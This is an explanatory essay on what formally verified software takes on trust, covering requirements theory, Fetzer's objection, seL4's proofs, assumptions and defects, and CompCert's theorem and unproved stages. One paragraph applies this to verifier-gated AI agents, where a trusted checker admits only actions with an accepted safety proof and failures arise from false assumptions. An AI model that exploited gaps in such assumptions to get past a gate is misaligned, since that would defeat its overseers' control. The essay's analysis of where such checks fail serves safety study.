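# What verified software takes on trust: seL4, CompCert and AI agents gated by a verifier

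## What a proof about a program does and does not establish

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program meets a written description of what it must do. A proof can cover every input, whereas testing checks only the inputs that somebody tried. The idea goes back to the late 1940s, when Alan Turing and John von Neumann each worked out how to prove a small program correct. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) gives this history and describes the field's aim, which was for programmers to debug a proof that a computer can check instead of debugging a program case by case.

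Researchers have since proved an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and several cryptographic libraries correct in this sense, yet people have still found bugs in and around such systems. What the theorems state explains how both can be true.

### How the proof works

A simple function computes the absolute value of a whole number x by returning −x if x is below zero and x otherwise. Proving it correct requires a specification, which formally states what the function must do. Here, the specification might be that the result is never negative and equals either x or −x. The proof also requires a formal model of the program, which describes mathematically what each instruction in the programming language does. The proof has two cases. If x is zero or more, the function returns x, which is not negative. If x is below zero, it returns −x, which is positive. Every whole number falls into one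 of these cases, so the proof is complete.

The choice of model matters more than it may seem to. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which hold values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest of these has no positive counterpart, and on an ordinary processor negating it gives the same negative number back. A proof that treats x as an unbounded whole number contains no mistake, and its conclusion is still false of the running program for that one input. With 32-bit numbers in the model, the case for negative x does not go through, and the author discovers the bug while trying to prove its absence. (Loops need one more device. Robert Floyd's method, published in 1967, attaches a statement to the loop and shows that it holds on entry and that each pass keeps it true.)

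Proofs about real programs are long and dull, and McCarthy notes that the pioneers never expected people to check them by hand. A proof checker is a small program that reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. It rejects a proof with a wrong step whether a person, a search program or a language model wrote it. In Isabelle/HOL, the proof software behind the seL4 operating-system kernel, only a small core of code can create theorems, and a separate small tool can check the proofs again. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* tells readers who worry about the proof to worry about its assumptions first, because these are much more likely to cause trouble.

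The checker is itself a program, so it needs to be checked too. McCarthy answered that many projects share a single checker, so it is worth a great deal of human scrutiny, and that people can also use it to check proofs about itself. He granted that the self-check is not conclusive in principle.

What comes out at the end has this form:

If the assumptions A hold, then every behaviour of the program P satisfies the specification S.

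A proof about a program shows that every possible behaviour of the program meets a specification, provided certain assumptions hold. An assumption is a condition that the proof uses but does not establish, for instance that the processor follows its manual. The theorem is strong because it covers every behaviour, but how much it establishes depends on the specification, which may require a lot or very little. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, a talk about seL4, Andronick contrasts a tool that shows only that a program never divides by zero with a proof that all the program's possible behaviours match a full specification. People call both "verified", and Andronick warns that even the stronger kind does not mean zero bugs.

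The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the code, hardware, tools and models that must be right for the proved claim to hold for the running system. It includes the proof checker but not a program that only searches for proofs, because the checker catches that program's mistakes.

### From the program to the world

A specification describes what a program does at its inputs and outputs. The customer usually wants an effect beyond those, such as a lift that stops level with the floor. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who worked on the theory of software requirements, explained how to connect the two in a series of papers. Zave dates the first to 1992 and the condensed version to 2000.

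Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine that the engineers build from the environment in which they install it. The requirement R is a condition that people want to be true of the environment. The domain knowledge W is what is true of the environment anyway, whatever the machine does. The specification S mentions only events and states that the machine and the environment share, such as a button press or a motor switch. (Jackson writes E for W, and other authors write D.) The design is adequate when

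W, S ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that R follows by logic from W and S, with no further knowledge of the environment.

Jackson's lift example illustrates the entailment. A sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after its motor is switched off. Both facts belong to W. The specification, S, requires the machine to switch the motor off when the sensor comes on. It follows that the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, although the machine can detect the car's position only through that sensor. If the brakes wear and the car coasts for 12 inches, the program still satisfies S, but the car stops 3.75 inches above the floor and passengers have to step down.

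A second example, which Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, credit to Jackson, comes from aviation. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing and is dangerous in the air, so software keeps it locked until the aircraft is on the ground. The pieces are these:

- R: the pilot can engage reverse thrust if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
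- W1: the aircraft is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning.
- W2: the wheel sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- S: the software permits reverse thrust if and only if it receives pulses.

By S, the software permits reverse thrust exactly when pulses arrive; by W2, pulses arrive exactly when the wheels turn; by W1, the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. R follows, and a proof checker would accept the derivation. Now suppose the aircraft lands on a wet runway and aquaplanes, so its tyres slide on a film of water without turning. W1 is false, because the aircraft is still moving on the runway. No pulses arrive, so the software keeps reverse thrust locked, as S requires. The pilot cannot brake with the engines, and R fails. The proof that the code meets S is still valid, so nobody will find the fault by rereading the code.

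A designer could replace wheel rotation with another sign of being on the ground, such as weight on the landing gear. That replaces one assumption with another, and relying on weight contributed to a real accident. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 overran a wet runway at Warsaw, and two people died. According to the Polish accident commission's report (1994), in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the aircraft's systems released the spoilers and thrust reversers only once the shock absorbers on both main landing legs had compressed. The right leg touched down 770 metres past the start of the runway. The left touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, with 1,275 metres of runway remaining. This logic was only part of the cause. The aircraft came in about 20 knots above the recommended speed with a tailwind over its limit, the crew did not break off the landing, and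 the commission calculated that in those conditions the aircraft needed more runway than there was.

When the entailment fails, Godfrey and colleagues list three repairs: strengthen the specification, establish more about the environment, or require less. They also distinguish proving things about a model, which is mathematics that a proof checker can check, from showing that the model is correct, which takes observation and is beyond a proof checker.

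### Five kinds of failure

McCarthy drew up a short list of what can still go wrong with a verified program: the machine may break, the manual may misdescribe the machine, the compiler may be faulty, the program that checks the proof may be faulty, and the specification may not describe what the customer wanted. If one merges the machine with its manual, widens that entry to take in the rest of the environment, and adds the unverified code that surrounds most verified components, the list becomes this:

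1. A false environment assumption. The hardware, the network, the users or the physics do not behave as A or W states. The aquaplaning aircraft belongs here.
2. A wrong or incomplete specification. The program does what S demands, and S is not what people needed or leaves out something that mattered. Jackson's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel indicated that a valve was shut while it was open. The indicator tracked the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve, and nobody had written down clearly what "shut" referred to.
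3. Unverified code at the edge. The proof covers one component, and the fault sits in the code that starts it, feeds it data or writes its results to disk.
4. A faulty build or proof tool. A compiler turns the proved source code into a program that behaves differently, or the tool that translates source code into its logical model gets a rule of the language wrong, in which case the theorem is true of a slightly different program.
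5. An error in the proof checker, which then accepts a proof of something false.

The line between a false assumption and a wrong specification is not sharp, because a designer who had known about aquaplaning would have written a different specification S. A workable test is whether S would have been enough if the world had been as the designers described it. For the thrust reverser it would have been, so the error was in the assumptions W.

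### Fetzer's objection

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification rested on a confusion. His target was C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that one can find out all the consequences of executing a program from its text by "purely deductive reasoning". The argument of Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, goes roughly as follows:

1. Program verification sets out to guarantee, by mathematics, how a program will perform.
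2. Mathematical proof gives certainty only about abstract objects. An algorithm is such an object, so people can prove things about it.
3. A program that a computer executes is part of a causal system, and people can know the behaviour of a causal system only through experience, which leaves room for error.
4. Therefore no proof can guarantee how a running program will perform.

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had made an earlier attack in 1979, arguing that mathematicians come to trust a proof because other mathematicians read it, and that nobody would read proofs about programs. Fetzer agreed with their conclusion but thought their reason was mistaken. Proof checkers have since greatly weakened the 1979 argument, because they can check every step of a proof that no person would finish reading. They don't weaken Fetzer's argument, which applies even when the proof is correct.

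In March 1989, ten researchers replied in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989) that Fetzer had attacked a straw man. They denied that the field aimed at an absolute guarantee about execution on hardware, and pointed to technical papers that carefully stated the limits of proof. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had held exactly the view he described. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to causal systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is not conclusive. He also denied having called verification useless; he objected to people who pursue it in the belief that it guarantees performance. After that clarification, the two sides disagreed more about what the field had promised than about what a proof can do.

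Other critics focused on the gap between abstract and physical things. The logician Jon Barwise surveyed them in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), a column for the American Mathematical Society. He reports a reply by the computer scientists Bevier, Smith and Young, who argued that a physical logic gate differs so little from its mathematical counterpart that the objection hardly matters, and that anyone who denies the connection must give up physical science too. This is convincing for logic gates, which engineers build to behave like their models, but much less so for runways. John Dobson and Brian Randell argued more modestly that experience can refute the claim that a program will execute correctly but can never prove it, and that a correctness proof shows only that certain kinds of error are impossible.

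Barwise answered that verification is applied mathematics, so a theorem about a model carries over to the world as far as the model fits. On this view, Fetzer's argument is sound, but it counts equally against every other use of mathematics in engineering, and people still calculate orbits. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most, but he had far less confidence in models of a system's surroundings and users. He held that many bugs in released programs come from situations the designers failed to anticipate. McCarthy made the same distinction using a program that directs aircraft to land. Whether its outputs are right for its inputs is a purely mathematical question, but a safe landing also depends on working sensors, obedient pilots and the absence of any aircraft outside the system.

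The mathematician Richard Dudley then noticed that the famous quotation from Hoare left out the words "in any given environment". Hoare had used them to describe where a program is executed, and they make his claim conditional. Barwise conceded the omission but doubted that it settled anything, because "environment" can mean the actual surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Fetzer is right if it means the actual surroundings, but if it means the description, proof is possible and is as useful as the description is accurate.

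In *Fetzer*, a much later reply sent to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) observes that verification compares a program with a specification, and that every program meets a trivially true specification by a one-step proof. This refutes the bare statement that verification is impossible, but it does not address the case Fetzer cared about, where the specification is a substantial claim about what a physical machine will do.

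The guarantee is conditional, but it still narrows down where a fault can be. If a verified program breaks its specification, then an assumption in A is false, the program that ran was not the one in the theorem, or the checker accepted a bad proof. Without the theorem, the fault could be anywhere in the code. The seL4 project makes this argument for its own list of assumptions, which reduces what a user must trust from many thousands of lines of code to a few specific items. The value of such a list depends on whether it is true and complete, and a proof about the program cannot establish either.

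In a verifier-gated AI agent, an untrusted part proposes actions and a trusted part allows only those with an accepted proof of safety. The agent's guarantee would depend on assumptions, as verified software's does, and these would include a formal description of the world. Where verified software has failed is therefore evidence about where such an agent would fail.

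## seL4: the assumptions of a verified operating-system kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode. It has unlimited access to the hardware, so one bug in it can defeat every protection above it. seL4 is a microkernel, which means its designers left out whatever an ordinary program could do instead. Device drivers, file systems and networking run outside it. The kernel supplies threads, address spaces, messages between programs, interrupt delivery and control over who may use what. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system.

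Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's creators, completed the first proof with his colleagues in July 2009. The developers publish both the assumptions behind the proofs and the security defects they fix, so anyone can check whether each defect stems from something the proofs assume.

### From the specification to the C code

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, described the kernel at three levels of detail and proved that each level does only what the level above it allows. The name for this relation is refinement. The scheduler, which decides what runs next, shows how the levels differ:

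- The abstract specification (4,900 lines in the language of Isabelle/HOL) lets the kernel pick any thread that is ready to run, or else the idle thread, which does nothing.
- The executable specification (13,000 lines) fixes the choice. It searches queues of threads from the highest priority down and takes the first one that is ready. A tool generates this level from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.
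- The C code (8,700 lines) does the same with arrays and pointers. The developers wrote it by hand so that they could make it fast.

Write σ for a state of the more abstract description, s for a state of the more concrete one, and R for the relation that pairs up corresponding states. For every step that the concrete description can take, the proof shows:

if R(σ, s) and s → s′, then some σ′ exists with σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′)

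If the C code and the specification start in corresponding states, they stay in corresponding states, so every run of the code matches a run that the specification allows. In these runs a user program may make any change to anything it has access to, so the theorem covers malicious programs too. As long as the assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes, never loops forever and checks all the arguments that programs pass to it.

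The abstract specification requires so little of the scheduler that it allows a kernel that always picks the idle thread. The C code cannot behave like that, because it also refines the executable specification, but someone who read only the abstract specification would learn nothing about priorities.

Most of the labour went into invariants, which are statements about the kernel's data that every operation must preserve. For example, every reference in use must point to an object of the expected type. The proof has more than 150 invariants, which took about 80% of the effort in the first of the two refinement steps. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, including 9 for reusable tools. The proof came to 200,000 lines, and Heiser puts the present proofs at well over a million.

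The verification also uncovered 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and a port to another processor had found before it began in earnest. Most were simple mistakes. For example, the interrupt controller on Arm returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but one place in the code checked for a null value instead. Klein and colleagues report that many of these mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

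The 2009 theorem does not show that the specification is any good. Later proofs partly addressed this by showing that the specification, and therefore the code, enforces integrity (a program cannot change data without authorisation) and confidentiality (it cannot learn data without authorisation). seL4 controls access through capabilities, which are tokens that each name one object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, and specify what the holder may do with it.

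Both theorems have their own conditions, which the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* sets out. Two components are safe from each other's writes only if neither has write access to the other. Confidentiality holds between the domains of a special scheduler, which are groups of threads that take turns on the processor, but not between arbitrary threads. Andronick therefore warns that a verified kernel does not make a system isolated. The kernel enforces whatever policy the system's designer gives it, even if that policy is bad.

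### The seven assumptions

seL4's current list of assumptions has seven entries.

The first assumption is that the kernel's assembly code is correct. On Arm, about 340 lines of assembly save the processor's registers when a program enters the kernel and give the hardware some commands it needs, because C can do neither. If this code failed to restore a register, a program could resume with another program's value in it, even though every theorem about the C code would still be true.

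The second assumption is that the processor works as the formal model predicts, runs within its operating conditions and has not been tampered with. Heiser's examples of what would break this assumption include radiation, overclocking and Rowhammer, an attack that reads the same memory rows so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A design error in the chip would also break it.

The third entry concerns the processor's caches, which hold copies of recently used memory, and its translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which holds copies of recently used address translations. When the originals change, the kernel has to issue commands to write the copies back or discard them. The formal model represents these commands as functions that change a separate record of the machine's state and don't affect the kernel's own behaviour. That is accurate only if the kernel uses the commands correctly.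 If it omits one, it may read stale data. It may also issue one in a situation where the hardware rejects it, a possibility the model leaves out.

The proof also assumes that the boot code is correct. This code is about 1,200 lines long and runs before the theorems begin to apply. The refinement argument shows that if the kernel's state matches the specification's before an operation, the two still match afterwards, so it needs the boot code to produce a first state that matches. If the boot code sets up the kernel's data wrongly, the invariants are false from the start, and proving that each operation preserves them doesn't show that they hold.

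The assumption about virtual memory is the least comfortable one. The kernel uses address translation to keep programs apart, and this use is fully proved. However, the kernel's own reads and writes go through the same translation, while the model treats kernel memory as a plain array of bytes. The developers worked out which conditions make this simplification accurate and proved that the kernel maintains them. The logic does not check that they found all the conditions. As they put it, "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions". Unlike a forgotten case elsewhere in the proof, a forgotten condition here would not cause any step to fail.

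The sixth entry is direct memory access (DMA), in which a device such as a network card reads and writes memory without going through the processor. A faulty driver could give the card an address in the kernel's memory, and the card would overwrite the kernel. The proof therefore assumes that such devices are absent or behave correctly, so someone has to verify their drivers. The list also includes a general warning about drivers, that on some architectures writing to a read-only device register can halt the system. *The Proof*, an older version of the list kept by the kernel's research group, Trustworthy Systems, lacks that warning.

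The last assumption, which applies only to confidentiality, is that the hardware model contains every channel through which information can flow. The developers say this is false. The theorem still holds because it covers secrecy only for channels in the model, which do not include timing.

For the C code, a tool ensures that the list of assumptions is complete. The developers list the kernel's entry points once by hand. According to *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the project's forum, the prover then follows every call from those points, and the proof fails unless each function it reaches has either a proof or an explicit assumption. No tool does this for the hardware. People have to read the manual or try a cache command to learn whether it can fail on a given processor.

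A comparison with 2009 shows that assumptions are hard to remove. Klein and colleagues assumed that the C compiler, 600 lines of assembly, the boot code, the cache and TLB management and the hardware were all correct, and they argued informally for their treatment of kernel memory. They described these limits as a choice about resources and cited other projects that had verified comparable parts. Since then, the assembly has shrunk, the list no longer includes the compiler on some architectures, and it now includes DMA and side channels. The boot code is still about 1,200 lines long. The older list mentions work to remove the DMA assumption using a hardware unit that restricts which memory a device can reach. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified configuration currently takes such a unit into account.

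### How the compiler left the list

The seL4 developers compile the kernel with GCC, a free C compiler with hundreds of thousands of lines of code and no correctness proof. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed GCC from the trusted base by checking its output for seL4, without proving anything about GCC in general. This method, called translation validation, treats the translator as untrusted and compares each result with its source.

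Their example function returns the average of two unsigned 32-bit numbers, (i + j) / 2. GCC turns it into three machine instructions, which add two registers, shift the sum right by one bit and return. The check then runs as follows:

1. A tool takes the mathematical meaning of the C function from the same Isabelle/HOL model that the 2009 proof uses.
2. A second tool, the decompiler, reads the machine code and works out what it computes, here (r1 + r0) >>> 1, where >>> means a shift to the right. It also produces a proof that this formula is accurate according to a formal model of the Arm instruction set.
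3. Both meanings go into a common form, a graph of elementary steps.
4. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, looks for inputs on which the two graphs give different results. If it establishes that there are none, the function passes.

Halving an unsigned number and shifting it right by one bit give the same answer, so the average passes. For large inputs the 32-bit sum wraps around, and both the C and binary versions return the wrong average. The check establishes only that the two versions agree, so finding errors they share requires a proof against the specification. A loop may run any number of times, so the tool picks matching points in the two versions and shows by induction that each pass through the binary loop corresponds to a pass through the C loop.

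Sewell and colleagues covered every function that already had a source-level proof, about 9,500 lines of C and 11,736 instructions. They used GCC 4.5.1 at its first optimisation level. At the second level, which seL4 normally used, they could handle most but not all of the kernel. Staying at the first level slowed system calls by 15 to 20%.

The method guards against misinterpretations of the C standard as well as bugs in GCC. Every C verifier has to use some interpretation of C, and the standard is ambiguous in places. If the check shows that the binary does what the C code means under the seL4 proof's interpretation, it no longer matters whether that interpretation or GCC's is correct.

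In exchange, users of the theorem must trust some new things. The solvers are large programs without the small trusted core that Isabelle/HOL has. Sewell and colleagues left one conversion into the graph form unproved and one of the search steps unchecked. The formal model of Arm rests on extensive testing against real chips. This is still a good trade, because an error in GCC now does harm only if an error in the checking tools hides it. One plan for further improvement was to replay the solver's reasoning inside Isabelle/HOL. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (Sewell, 2014) had the theory in place, but its example was incomplete. The current assumption list still includes the solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, with the acknowledgement that they offer less assurance than the theorem provers.

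An alternative was CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the binary it produces behaves as the C source does. Sewell and colleagues compiled the seL4 source with it and found the result unsatisfactory. CompCert's proof uses CompCert's definition of C, while the proof that the seL4 source meets its specification uses seL4's. If the definitions differ anywhere that matters to the kernel, the two theorems do not together show that the binary meets the specification, even though both are true.

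The two definitions of C probably differ, because kernels deliberately break the C standard. For instance, a C program is supposed to get its memory from the standard library, but a kernel is what provides that memory. Proving that the definitions agree would also have been awkward. The two proofs were written in different theorem provers with incompatible logics, and because of how the seL4 model represents programs, the equivalence proof would have had to be redone for each program. Heiser gives the same reason for checking the binary directly, which is that nothing guarantees that C has the same meaning in a compiler as in a proof. Joining two verified components therefore takes a third proof, about the interface between them, and for seL4 that proof would have been harder than working from the binary.

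### Which kernels the theorems cover

Each seL4 proof applies to one configuration, meaning one processor architecture with one set of build options. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's list of verified configurations with newer results announced in its *seL4 News*.

| Configuration | Code meets specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | yes | yes | yes |
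| 32-bit Arm with virtualisation | yes | not listed | not listed |
| 64-bit Arm with virtualisation | yes | yes, since 2026 | not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | announced in 2021, not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V with processor-time budgets | yes, since 2026 | not listed | not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | not listed | not listed |

So the list includes the full chain from security property to machine code for only one 32-bit board. Heiser (2021), in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, announced the binary result for 64-bit RISC-V. Translation validation applies to one binary at a time, so anyone who wants that guarantee for a new RISC-V build has to run the check on it. On x86 and 64-bit Arm, a cautious user should count the compiler as an assumption.

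seL4's proofs cover only a single processor core. Most current processors have several cores, so this leaves out a large share of actual use. The developers are working on extending the proofs to multiple cores.

New features are verified late because changes take so much effort to verify. Heiser says that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Early on, Klein and colleagues added a new kind of capability for replies to messages. The change touched less than 5% of the code but broke so many invariants that verifying the kernel again took 17% of the original effort.

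The proof also applies only to particular build settings. Before July 2026, the default settings for one 32-bit Arm version differed from those in the proof, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026). A developer who built that version with the defaults got a kernel configuration that the proof did not cover.

### Timing channels and speculative execution

Suppose two programs share a processor and the first holds a secret key. When the first program uses the key, it loads memory into the cache and pushes out some of the second program's data. The second program then times its own memory accesses, and the slow ones show which parts of the cache the first program used. If that pattern depends on the key, some of the key has leaked, even though the second program read only memory it was allowed to read.

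The seL4 model cannot represent this attack because it describes the processor at the level of the instruction set, which specifies the result of each instruction but deliberately omits its timing. The confidentiality proof covers storage channels inside the kernel, such as a field that one program can influence and another can read.

Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, made this gap much wider. Processors predict which instructions will come next and execute them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache. An attacker can steer the predictions so that the discarded instructions touch secret data, and can then read the traces by timing. At the level of the instruction set, those instructions never ran. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 releases* lists mitigations for both attacks on x86 in version 9.0.0. No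 theorem changed, because the x86 kernel had no confidentiality proof and the theorem on the other architectures already excluded timing.

The seL4 researchers' answer is time protection. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, compares it with memory protection, which operating systems already provide. Memory protection stops one program from reading another's data, and time protection also stops it from affecting the other's speed through shared hardware. The kernel can divide a shared resource, for example by giving each domain its own portion of a cache. It can also reset the resource when it switches between domains and make every switch take the same time, so that the duration of the reset reveals nothing.

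Software can do neither without hardware support. The kernel needs a complete account of the hidden state that affects timing and a way to divide or clear each piece of it, but ordinary instruction-set manuals don't guarantee either. Sison says that the effort to prove time protection for seL4 relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software. Such a proof would replace the assumption that the model contains every channel, which is known to be false, with the assumption that the processor meets the contract, which a chip designer could make true. In March 2026, Heiser still described this work as in progress.

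seL4's developers also calculated upper bounds on how long each kernel operation can take, which matters for systems that must react by a deadline. The calculation assumes that the duration of every processor instruction is known. Arm stopped publishing those figures, so the analysis became outdated without any change to the kernel. The researchers have since redone it for RISC-V processors with open designs.

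### Attacks, deployments and defects

The best-known field test of seL4 was part of the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Engineers moved the software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter onto the kernel. A red team, a group of experts hired to attack the system, started with full control of a Linux virtual machine on board and failed to break out of it. In 2021, DARPA invited visitors at the DEF CON hacking conference to "steal this drone", and Heiser reports that nobody compromised the system. He adds that the Chinese carmaker NIO has shipped seL4 in electric cars since 2024.

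These exercises are good evidence that seL4 can contain an attacker who already controls one component, as the integrity theorem states. They are weaker evidence about rare faults, because an attacker with limited time tries only a few routes. The release notes are a better source on those faults.

Releases 13.0.0, 14.0.0 and 16.0.0, which appeared between July 2024 and July 2026, list seven security-relevant defects. Four of them affected only configurations without a proof:

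- The kernel followed a null pointer on Arm systems with several cores and virtualisation, and crashed.
- A cache command on a page without write permission crashed the kernel on 64-bit Arm without virtualisation.
- Faulty bookkeeping for virtual processors on x86 let a program crash the kernel. Neutrality, a company that builds on seL4, found and fixed this one.
- On x86, a malicious guest and the program managing it could together run code of their choice inside the kernel.

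The first two are in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024), the third is in its *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025), and the fourth is in the notes for 16.0.0. The fourth is as severe as a kernel defect can be, and it shows that the name "seL4" guarantees little outside the verified configurations.

The other three defects were in areas that the proofs take on trust. The worst became known in July 2026. A program on 32-bit Arm could make the kernel attempt a cache operation on a page of memory that was no longer mapped. The attempt causes a processor fault, and a fault inside the kernel crashes the whole system. The defect was in every earlier version and affected verified configurations. An attacker needs authority to map and unmap memory, which components in systems with a fixed design generally lack, but the seL4 Foundation still rates the defect critical.

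The proof did not cover this fault because of the third assumption on the list. In the model, a cache command has no effect on the kernel's behaviour, so the developers did not have to prove that the page was still mapped. As a remedy, Klein and colleagues had described in 2009 how to add rules for using the hardware to the model as assertions, each of which must then be proved to hold. Their example was that every change to a page table must come with a TLB flush. A similar assertion about mapped pages would have exposed the missing check, but somebody would have had to think of it. The developers came close to finding the fault in 2024, when they fixed the 64-bit cache crash and noted that 32-bit configurations were not affected. That was true of the 64-bit fault, but the 32-bit one went unnoticed for another two years.

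The second of the three, also from July 2026, was in context switching. The kernel did not keep one Arm register separate between threads, so in systems with virtualisation one guest operating system could overwrite a value that another was about to read. The proof can miss this kind of failure because it takes the assembly code on trust. The third dates from 2024. When the kernel cleared memory on some Arm platforms, it did not fully flush the zeros from the cache, so a program that bypassed the cache could still read the old contents. The seL4 Foundation thought it unlikely that anyone could exploit this in a real system.

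All three are false environment assumptions in the scheme of the previous section, and all three fall under entries already on the list. The list was therefore a good guide to where defects would arise, but it did not help anyone find them sooner, since two of these three had been in the code from the beginning on 32-bit Arm.

The seL4 Foundation claims that verified code has had no functional-correctness defects since 2009, and acknowledges small ones in every class of unverified code, even in verified configurations. The lack of defects in verified code is partly a matter of definition, because a functional-correctness defect is a departure of the code from its specification, which the theorem rules out. It is still evidence about the tools. If the model of C had been wrong, or if Isabelle/HOL had accepted a bad proof, verified code could have departed from its specification in use, but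 more than 15 years of tests and deployment have not turned up a case. "Small" is a less accurate description of the defects in unverified code now that one of them can stop the whole machine.

Proving a further property of a verified kernel can reveal faults that the earlier proof did not. The 64-bit Arm kernel gained a configuration verified for functional correctness in 2024. The seL4 Foundation records that two developers, while proving integrity for it, each found that the kernel could sometimes undo a change to a virtual machine's timer registers. A functional-correctness proof does not rule out such behaviour if the specification prescribes it, or if the fault is in code that the proof assumes to be correct.

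For version 17.0.0, released later in 2026, the developers audited the parts of verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. The seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues that the release fixes.

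## CompCert: the theorem and the unproved stages around it

The seL4 developers check GCC's output for one program and have to repeat the check for every new build. CompCert's developers proved a theorem about the compiler itself, so it applies to any C program compiled with it. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues at Inria, the French computer science research institute, released the first public version in March 2008, and the company AbsInt has marketed and supported the compiler since 2014. According to the CompCert manual, the compiler accepts almost all of modern C, and the code it generates for 64-bit Arm reaches about 90% of the performance of code from GCC 11 at the first optimisation level.

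Many CompCert users write software for aircraft and nuclear plants. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* reports that CompCert was qualified at the beginning of 2026 for an onboard computer of the ATR 42 and 72 airliners. The manufacturer may now replace some tests of the machine code with proofs about the C source. This is safe only if the theorem's conditions hold and the stages outside the theorem work.

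### What the theorem states

Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, writes S ⇓ B when program S can run with observable behaviour B. A behaviour is the sequence of a program's inputs and outputs, together with whether and how the program ends. Comp(S) = OK(C) means that the compiler turned S into C without reporting an error. Safe(S) means that no possible run of S goes wrong, for instance by reading past the end of an array. The theorem is then:

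If Comp(S) = OK(C) and Safe(S), then for every behaviour B, C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B.

In words, the compiled program does only things that the source program could have done. The implication holds in only one direction because C leaves some choices open. If an expression calls two functions that each print a letter, the C standard often allows either order, and the compiler may choose one. The compiled program then has fewer possible behaviours than the source, which is another case of refinement.

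Leroy first proved the opposite direction, that every safe behaviour of the source is also a behaviour of the compiled code, because it is easier. He then proved that the assembly language is deterministic, so the compiled code has only one behaviour for given inputs and can't have an extra, unwanted one. Together these results give the theorem. A proof that the source meets a specification then applies to the compiled code too, provided the specification rules out runs that go wrong.

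A compiler that rejects every program would satisfy this theorem, as Leroy points out. He leaves it to testing to determine whether the compiler succeeds on useful programs. The theorem rules out silent wrong-code bugs, in which the compiler produces a program with the wrong behaviour and gives no warning.

The requirement that the source be safe leaves out much real C code. C has many operations with undefined behaviour, which means the standard allows anything to happen once a program performs one. CompCert's formal definition of C represents most of them as states with no next step, and the proof requires the compiled program to match only the steps that the source can take. *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (Monniaux, 2023) gives the example of a function that writes to a ten-entry array and lets the user choose how many entries to write. Compiled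 with CompCert and given the number 9, the program prints "normal". Given 12, it writes past the end of the array, overwrites the function's return address, and jumps into a function called "quack" that nothing in the program calls. GCC's version does the same. CompCert's theorem still holds because the source program was not safe. Somebody has to establish safety separately, either by proof or with a static analyser, a tool that examines a program without running it.

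Without this condition, the compiler would have to keep useless instructions. Suppose a program divides by zero and never uses the result. If the compiler deletes the division, the compiled program no longer goes wrong, so its behaviour differs from the source's. The CompCert manual covers this case by requiring the compiled behaviour to "improve" on an allowed source behaviour, where replacing an undefined result with a definite one counts as an improvement.

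The theorem also depends on the developers' mathematical definitions of C and assembly, which they wrote after reading the C standard and the processor manuals. If the definition of an instruction is wrong, the compiler can use that instruction in a way that is correct by the definition but wrong on the chip. Observable behaviour does not include execution time or memory use, so the theorem does not prevent the compiler from changing either.

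### A C file's path through the compiler

The proof covers only the stages between reading the source text and generating machine code. The table lists the stages a file passes through from start to finish, based on the manual and *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022).

| Stage | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Inserts header files and expands abbreviations | trusted, external program |
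| Lexing | Splits the text into words and symbols | trusted |
| Pre-parser | Works out which names stand for types | trusted |
| Parser | Builds a syntax tree | proved against a formal grammar |
| Elaboration | Simplifies the tree and adds types | trusted |
| Type checker | Checks the types in the simplified tree | proved |
| 15 compilation passes | Turn the tree into abstract assembly code and optimise it | proved |
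| Expansion | Replaces pseudo-instructions with real ones | trusted |
| Printing | Writes the instructions out as text | trusted |
| Assembling and linking | Produce the executable file | trusted, external programs |

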